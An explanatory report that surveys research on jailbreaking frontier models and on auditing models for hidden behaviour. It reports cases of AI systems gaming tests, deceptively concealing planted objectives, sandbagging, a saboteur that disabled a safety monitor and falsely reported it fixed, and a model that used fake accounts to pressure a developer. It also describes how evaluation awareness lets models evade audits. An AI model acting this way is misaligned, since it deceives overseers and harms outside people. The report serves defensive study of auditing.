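The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. They found one for every system tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological weapons. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes and a publicly known technique, while the second took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times the effort.

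The improvement was uneven. AISI found it much easier to attack the same systems on other subjects, which developers defend less heavily. It saw less progress in open-weight models, because users can cheaply train away a model's refusals and switch off any separate filter. Davies, who leads the AISI red team, estimated in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

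The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for a later system, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, then ran them all against four closed models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A working one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending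 more than $14,200.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, but they calculate it in different ways. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The success rate was about 3% per attempt but 100% per model, because all 22 failed at least once.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of tries per request. If each independent try has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that an attack with a 1% chance per try reaches about 60% after 90 tries without becoming any better.

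Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack was tried 392 times on each request and the second only once. They also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

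The choice of grader can change the result even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a grader that looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time according to a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help with the request.

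A grader can also be equally accurate on two models and still rank them wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each model succeed and the grader judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the grader tends to miss successful attacks on the first and raise false alarms on the second.

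The test requests may not measure the intended harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from one published set that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, but seven were borderline and two were harmless. A sensible model could therefore show a high attack success rate on such a set.

For these reasons the company can't tell which model is safest by comparing Cisco's figures with FAR.AI's or with the US government's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models. To compare two candidates, it would have to test both with the same requests, number of tries and grader, then check a sample of the grades for each model by hand.

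### Lower bounds on the worst case

Every failure a red team finds sets a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. More testing can raise that bound, but a clean result never sets an upper bound, because an untried input may produce worse behavior.

The same reasoning applies to effort. When AISI experts break a system in seven hours, they show that people with their skills and access can do it in that time, but a better method might be faster. Similarly, FAR.AI spent $14,200 on one search that failed, and someone with a different idea might spend much less.

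Two competent red teams got very different results on GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, so by the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of attacks assembled in that way would work. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. AISI had extensive grey-box access, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses before FAR.AI began. Even so, FAR.AI's clean result covered only combinations of known techniques, whereas AISI was free to invent new ones.

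Tests of what a model can do have the same limit. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which had taken five months to build. One of them needed just over five hours. AISI said the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Models that recognise a test and behave differently would further widen the gap between measured and actual ability.

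New attack methods can also overturn an old clean result, even if the model hasn't changed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The company would have to learn of such a technique and add its own defences. An attacker trying to hijack the company's coding agent could download the same weights and practise in private indefinitely.

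## Searching for hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for

A red team usually knows what failure it wants to cause and searches for inputs that cause it. The company doesn't know what flaw its model might have, so its auditor has to find both the flaw and the inputs that trigger it.

An auditor's ability to find unknown flaws is also hard to measure. If an audit of a real model finds nothing, the model may be clean or the search may have failed, and nobody knows which. Auditing games avoid this problem by using a model with a known flaw. One team trains the flaw into the model, another investigates without knowing what it is, and the first team checks the findings. Repeating the game with many flawed models gives a detection rate. Some games also include clean models, which gives a false-positive rate.

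### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the game that most later work builds on, and described it in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The game is based on a real weakness in how developers train chatbots. A second AI, called a reward model, imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

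The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had learned from the documents that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained it never to reveal this.

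Four teams then investigated the model. According to a reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, only the first two teams could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could send the model messages but had no access to its weights or training data. After an open-ended search, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

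Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward models' supposed mistakes. They could then read the full list or ask the model for it. One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which features became active.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning worked just as well as the autoencoder. But the autoencoder did better at explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. The search only turned up more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

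The fourth team failed to find the cause, though conversation alone gave auditors some clues. The model behaved oddly in many ways and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started a private-looking note and had the model continue it, the model sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

The company would have the weights but probably not the training data, and none of the four teams had that combination. The three successes are weak evidence that the company could find a hidden objective. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real flaw.

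In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar "model organism" (a model with a planted behaviour) from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it harder not to reveal its hidden objective, using conversations in which an automated red team had tried to extract it. Afterwards the model almost never revealed the objective, even to a red team that already knew it.

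Two techniques from the original game also rarely worked on the new model. One has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other has it continue a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely. They had revealed the original model's secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively, but both rates were close to zero for the new model.

The replication found one clue in the model's internals. A feature in a publicly available autoencoder became active when the model exploited a reward model's mistake and when it processed the training documents about those mistakes. In the unmodified Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology. The researchers knew what they were looking for and did not run an auditing game, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed or understood the feature.

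### Automated auditors and AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned what was hidden in a model can't repeat the exercise on it. Researchers therefore use auditing agents, which are language models that send prompts to another model and generate a report of the findings. Petri, an open-source agent from Anthropic, turns short descriptions of scenarios into long conversations with the model under test. A judge model then scores each conversation for worrying behaviour.

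In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that returns the answers a test expects without solving the problem.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each version not to confess to the behaviour, also in two ways. The milder method gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

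The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, many prompts | The model continues raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
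| User sampling, many prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | The model continues an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Petri conversations | The agent reads results from 106 standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Altered activations push the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

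In the three best tools, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. When the agent had to write each prompt itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The agent's success varied widely with how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, perhaps because continuing a document resembles how they learned the behaviour.

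Tools that use the model's internals helped only on the easiest group, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models with demonstrations and mild concealment training, and lowered success by about 4 points on models with the stronger training. They could still be valuable in individual cases. One of the easier models was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe another model's activations). But two of the tools that don't use internals reached 15.

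Sheshadri and colleagues describe a recurring problem they call the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can produce good evidence that the agent doesn't use. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the simple version of text completion, it never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

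The agent also misread good evidence. In the model that wrote code to fit the tests, the autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. A stronger agent might do better, but this failure matters for the company's coding agent because writing code to fit the tests could let broken software pass them.

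### False alarms and clean models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives success rates but no false-positive rate. The agent also works from the premise that there is something to find, and it submits ten guesses whatever it sees, so it would presumably submit ten for a clean model too. The company has a different task, because it must decide whether its model has a hidden behaviour at all.

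The missing number matters a lot if hidden behaviours are rare. Suppose 1% of downloadable models have one, and a method flags 58% of these but also 10% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about six of the ten flawed ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one in 18 flagged models would be flawed. If the method did not flag the company's model, the chance of a hidden behaviour would fall from 1% to about 0.5%.

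In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include two clean versions of an internal Anthropic model, alongside three they had trained to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit.

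Anthropic's version of Petri held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability of being a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model.

The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour, hid these cases. The human auditor found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

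With only two clean models, the lack of false alarms is weak evidence. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The auditor also knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The company can still copy two features of this audit by having someone read the worst conversations in full and by running the same audit on a similar model it already trusts, to see how many suspicious results that model produces.

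### Narrow secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to be loyal to an unnamed politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even to commit violence. Otherwise, they behaved normally.

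To keep the loyalty this narrow, the researchers included many examples in which the model should refuse, such as requests from an equally extreme user who supported a different politician. The finished models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations designed to activate it, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. Without the refusal examples, the rate for conversations about another politician was 19%.

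The researchers then tried five fixed black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilled answers, and varied how much the auditor was told. No technique found the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties. Telling the auditor what kind of user activated the behaviour made no difference. Once the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the best result for any technique on any model was 17%. Knowing both the politician and the activating condition raised the maximum to 33%.

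Each result comes from only 30 attempts, so a technique that never worked could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%. The loyalty may also have been hard to find partly because it was fragile. Even when Petri was given full details of what to look for, it activated the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models.

Petri also produced false alarms. Given the same full description, it got the smallest untrained Qwen model to produce loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, a higher rate than for any of the three trained models. A weak model may go along with an extreme request whichever politician it concerns. The fixed techniques left no false alarms on untrained models once the researchers had checked every positive result by hand. Across all the models, a third of the answers that the automated judge flagged were false positives.

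A better test is to swap the politician and see whether the model's behaviour changes. With the fixed techniques and full information, the 7-billion-weight model showed the loyalty in 18% of attempts for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for each of four others. An auditor could in principle repeat this for every plausible beneficiary and condition. But testing 100 beneficiaries under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, and the list might still omit the right pair.

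Checking the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were harmful. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were harmful, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

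These counts are tiny, and the top rating missed many harmful examples. A random hundred examples from the first mixture should contain about 12 harmful ones, and the monitor gave five of them the top rating. But one real example is enough to start an investigation, and the black-box techniques found almost nothing in models trained on these mixtures, even when the auditor knew which politician was involved. The company could use this method only if the developer had published all the training data.

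### Hidden preferences and a clean reference model

Training data that looks harmless can also carry a bias. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a small Llama model to prefer owls, then trained a second copy to match the first copy's word probabilities on unrelated subjects. The second copy acquired the preference although the training text never expressed it. They also made a model that preferred the soft drink Fanta, as a developer might for covert advertising.

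Petri was told to look for preferences, but not which ones. It identified the owl preference in 37% of 30 sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. The AuditBench agent identified them in 13% and 17%. A real auditor would find these results harder to act on, because the correct answer would be one of many suggestions and the auditor wouldn't know which one was correct.

Talaei and colleagues made the hidden preferences easier to detect by using the clean model from which the suspect model was derived. They attached a small component to the clean model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on ordinary requests. The component was too small to copy every difference between the models, so it mostly learned the strongest consistent difference, which was the hidden preference. The resulting model expressed the preference much more openly. Petri then found the owl preference in 70% of sessions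 and the Fanta preference in all of them.

Larger components learned the preference too, but exposed it less. The researchers attribute part of the method's success to a similarity between the small component and the way they planted the bias, so the method may work less well on biases from other sources. It also needs a trusted reference model, which the company would have if its candidate were a fine-tuned version of a model it already trusted. If the same developer trained both versions, however, both might have the flaw, and comparing them would not reveal it.

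### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

All these experiments used flaws that researchers had planted. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, the success rates overstate how often audits would find natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since brief training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be more spread out.

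Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) tested the objection by training the same harmless habits into models in different ways. One habit was mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a model showed a habit about equally often, then tried to identify it from the model's internals. Using activation oracles, they identified the habit on average 41.1% of the time in models they had trained directly and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

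The researchers also mixed the habit into a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. These versions were often among the hardest to read, averaging 10.8%. But the ranking of training methods changed with the habit, the base model and the interpretability tool, so the researchers could not give a general correction for how much easier planted flaws are to read than natural ones.

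Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. It describes a model trained to answer "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. When asked to explain a decision, the model gave no reasons, so an auditor could learn less from talking to it than to an undamaged model.

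When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models by a gentler method, the models' general abilities recovered. Those that recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate activations favour. The researchers saw the same pattern in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. A tool can therefore do badly in a test because planting the hidden behaviour damaged the model.

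The two studies mostly used models with one or two billion weights, far smaller than the company's candidate would probably be. AuditBench used a much larger model and also found that the planting method changed the results. Its remedy is to test each tool on models made in many different ways, since nobody knows which method produces flaws most like real ones. That guards against trusting a tool that works on only one kind of planted flaw, but it doesn't measure how often the tool detects natural flaws. Measuring that would require models whose natural flaws somebody had already found, and these would tend to be the easier ones to find.

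The objection is strongest for accidental flaws. The experiments are closer to the threat from a malicious developer, who would plant a behaviour deliberately, much as the researchers did. The developer could also choose the method that is hardest to detect. AuditBench and Petri are public, so the developer could run them before release and keep training the model until they found nothing. If the company then ran the same tools with the same prompts, it would learn very little from a clean result.

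## Models that behave differently when tested

Sandbagging and evaluation awareness can both distort the results of red teams and auditing agents. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. It undermines claims about what a model can do, because a coding agent that fails a hacking test may still be able to hack. Evaluation awareness mainly undermines claims about how a model will act. An agent might leave credentials alone only because it recognises that it is being tested. Either can occur without the other. A malicious developer can train a model to do badly on anything that resembles a hacking exercise, and a model can recognise that it is probably being tested and still act as it otherwise would.

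By the rule of three, if a model completes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other n(1 − r) tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the limit rises to 3/(n(1 − r)). If r is 96%, 3,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 120, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. Auditors seldom know r, or whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

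### The sandbagging game

Researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran an auditing game to test whether auditors can detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black et al., *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a password. The organisers could use the password to prove that the hidden ability existed, because each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with it on at least one task.

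The red team trained both sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave some of the models odd behaviors to attract suspicion. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew was not sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team did | Blue team's belief that it sandbagged | Belief after fine-tuning access |
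|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It was suspicious of all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its beliefs, but it still ranked the models badly.

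Most of the errors came from black-box methods. The team tried many prompts, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than an honest model. Honest models often improved as much or more, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half. The team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they had expected more from a model that appeared to be larger, but Yew was a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers.

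Deception probes, small classifiers trained to recognise dishonesty in a model's activations, did better. They gave Cedar elevated scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, so the team didn't rely on them.

The researchers studied ten methods, but tried three of them only after the game, when they knew the answers. They found no strong evidence that any of those three would have changed the outcome. One difficulty was that passwords can be obscure. Oak's depended on whether the list of available tools was indented by two spaces or the usual four.

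### What fine-tuning recovered

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models. The team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution that a Claude model had written for a test question, then ran the test again. Cedar improved so much that the team correctly changed its mind about it. The team also became less suspicious of Maple, which brought its score to two out of five.

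The team then wrongly cleared Oak because it ran out of time to train the model on a hacking challenge. Cedar held back on many tasks, so training it on a single science example also raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak held back only on hacking, and training it on examples from other tasks made no difference. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking example, its hacking score rose by 35 points, whereas giving it its password raised the score by only 13.

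Fine-tuning works because a sandbagging model still has the ability, and one demonstration can be enough to bring it out. But an honest model may also score below its ability, because it may use the wrong answer format or stop working on a problem too early, and a good example can correct this. An improvement therefore shows that the original score was too low, but not that the model was concealing anything. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, so the team went on suspecting it, but the trusted reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way.

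Detecting sandbagging matters less if the company only wants to know what the model can do, since it can fine-tune the model and then measure its score. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* still recommends continuing to work on detection, because a model that sandbags may also deceive in other ways. It adds that fine-tuning may be impractical for open-ended work, where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer.

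The game's favourable result may also hold only for models with passwords. A model that reasons about when to hold back could perform well whenever it recognises training and sandbag elsewhere. Its written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging, though, whereas Cedar and Oak had learned their behaviour without such reasoning. Taylor and colleagues don't offer a general detection rate, because they had only one blue team and ten models, including five easier ones in a trial game.

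For the company, fine-tuning is most useful on the coding agent. Before deciding which systems the agent may access, the company can train a copy on a few solved hacking exercises and measure how much its score improves. The score after training is a lower bound on the agent's ability. Sandbagging is less of a concern for the summariser, because staff would see the poor summaries.

### How often models recognise a test

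A model's ability to recognise a test is different from its tendency to think about tests unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures the ability by asking models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best score among nine leading models was 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents at work, the best score was 0.95, which makes tests of coding agents harder to trust.

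Models can recognise that they are being tested without disclosing it. When AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

Newer models can be far more likely to suspect a test. In AISI's latest tests, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

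Anthropic reports that awareness of being evaluated appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored the transcripts using evidence from Mythos 5.2's internals, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

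Open-weight models vary widely in how well they distinguish tests from real conversations. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them, with up to 32 billion weights, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. Part of this skill was only a response to formatting. On prompts whose format didn't give away the answer, the best score was 0.622, and one Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

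The effect of model size depends on what researchers measure. Nayan and colleagues found that a model ten times larger scored only about 0.07 higher, and training a model to follow instructions often mattered more. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined activations instead of answers in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. Across 15 models with up to 70 billion weights, they found that the internal signal grew predictably with size.

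A model can also have internal signals that distinguish tests from real use without voicing suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal in all six open-weight models it studied that separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Yet even the model that hinted at suspicion most often did so in only 6.1% of its answers, and most of those hints were weak. The prompts with the strongest internal signal were not reliably the ones that drew a comment. Some of the signal may reflect formatting, because the test prompts were benchmark questions and the real ones were ordinary chats. Even so, the company can't conclude that its model has failed to recognise a test just because the model doesn't voice suspicion.

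Some recent Chinese open-weight models score much higher. Neo Research placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised the test and adjusted their responses. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the newer Kimi K3 mentioned the grader, a reference solution and the construction of the test, all three, in about 20% of runs. No Claude or GPT model did so in more than 2% of runs.

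### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Models that say they suspect a test often behave more safely, but the suspicion may not be the cause. A blatantly dangerous request may prompt both a remark about testing and a refusal that would have happened anyway. To check whether the suspicion matters, researchers add such remarks to a model's written reasoning, or remove them, and see whether its behaviour changes.

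Results conflict on how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. But Knecht and colleagues found that awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, as summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

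The disagreement may arise partly because suspicion takes different forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes a model that thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from one that thinks the user is testing its limits. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the first than when it thought the second. When the researchers inserted remarks expressing one of these beliefs into reasoning that had none, 10 of the 11 remarks shifted compliance in the expected direction. Averaging over both kinds of suspicion could therefore hide opposite effects.

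Nayan and colleagues varied the prompt instead. They sent harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, as one would expect if they behave better under observation. But telling them that the situation was real reduced it further, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 points in one case. These models evidently respond to how serious a request seems as well as to whether it is a test. The researchers also found that different measures of awareness were largely unrelated, so a low score on one is poor evidence that a model will behave the same in use as in testing.

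Even a developer with full access can struggle to tell why a model behaved as it did in a test. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up work, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. Heidari and colleagues describe another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

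### Remedies for someone who holds the weights

The company can start by making its tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, rebuilt Petri's test environment to imitate a real coding assistant, copying the assistant's tools and the pattern of its requests. They gave models pairs of transcripts, one from the simulation and one from AISI's own work, and asked which was the test. On ordinary tasks the best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

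The disguise worked less well when the tasks offered an opportunity for sabotage. All the models still rated these transcripts as more test-like than real work. The researchers found no sabotage, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught. An opportunity to misbehave can make a task look staged even when the tools are convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that a plausible task matters more than a realistic scenario.

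The company has an advantage in making realistic tests because it can use its own code and last year's tasks. If the test tasks match the real ones, a model that suspects a test should also suspect one during real work, so its behaviour in the tests would still be informative. This doesn't work for the rare situations the company worries about most, such as an agent coming across an administrator's password, because the company has few real examples to copy.

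Fine-tuning can draw out an ability when the auditor has correct answers to train the model on, but it can't show what the model would do when it thinks it is unobserved, because nobody has correct examples of that behaviour. Training the model to behave well in a staged scenario would change the behaviour the company wants to measure.

Holding the weights allows a more direct approach, which is to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they told the model it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. For each pair they recorded the activations at one layer, then averaged the differences:

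v = (1/16) · Σ (a_real − a_test)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should make it treat the situation as more real, and subtracting v should do the opposite. Subtracting v did make the models express more suspicion, but adding it didn't consistently reduce their suspicion, which was already close to zero. Strong changes in either direction could break a model, and one sometimes returned empty answers.

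The technique has exposed hidden behaviour in at least one case where researchers had planted it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Anthropic also tried the technique on Claude Opus 4.6, which had no planted flaw. According to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one representation of testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing the others had much smaller effects.

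If the company finds more misbehaviour after such a change, and random changes of the same size don't have the same effect, it has good reason to distrust the original clean result. If it finds no increase, the model may be sound, or the company may have suppressed the wrong representation. Anthropic's uneven results suggest that the second explanation is a real possibility.

To decide how far to trust an assessment, Redwood Research suggests measuring a model's ability to evade detection, including its ability to recognise tests. For example, the company could show the candidate transcripts of its own tests mixed with transcripts of real work, and ask it to pick out the tests. A score near chance would be mildly reassuring, but the model could sandbag on this test too.

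### Why audits may become harder

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for AISI and identified more than twenty ways oversight of AI could weaken. They list evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, as a growing threat that already casts doubt on some audits. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing methods largely work on today's models but depend on properties that may not last. For example, models currently do much of their reasoning in readable text, but future designs might do it in internal states that nobody can read.

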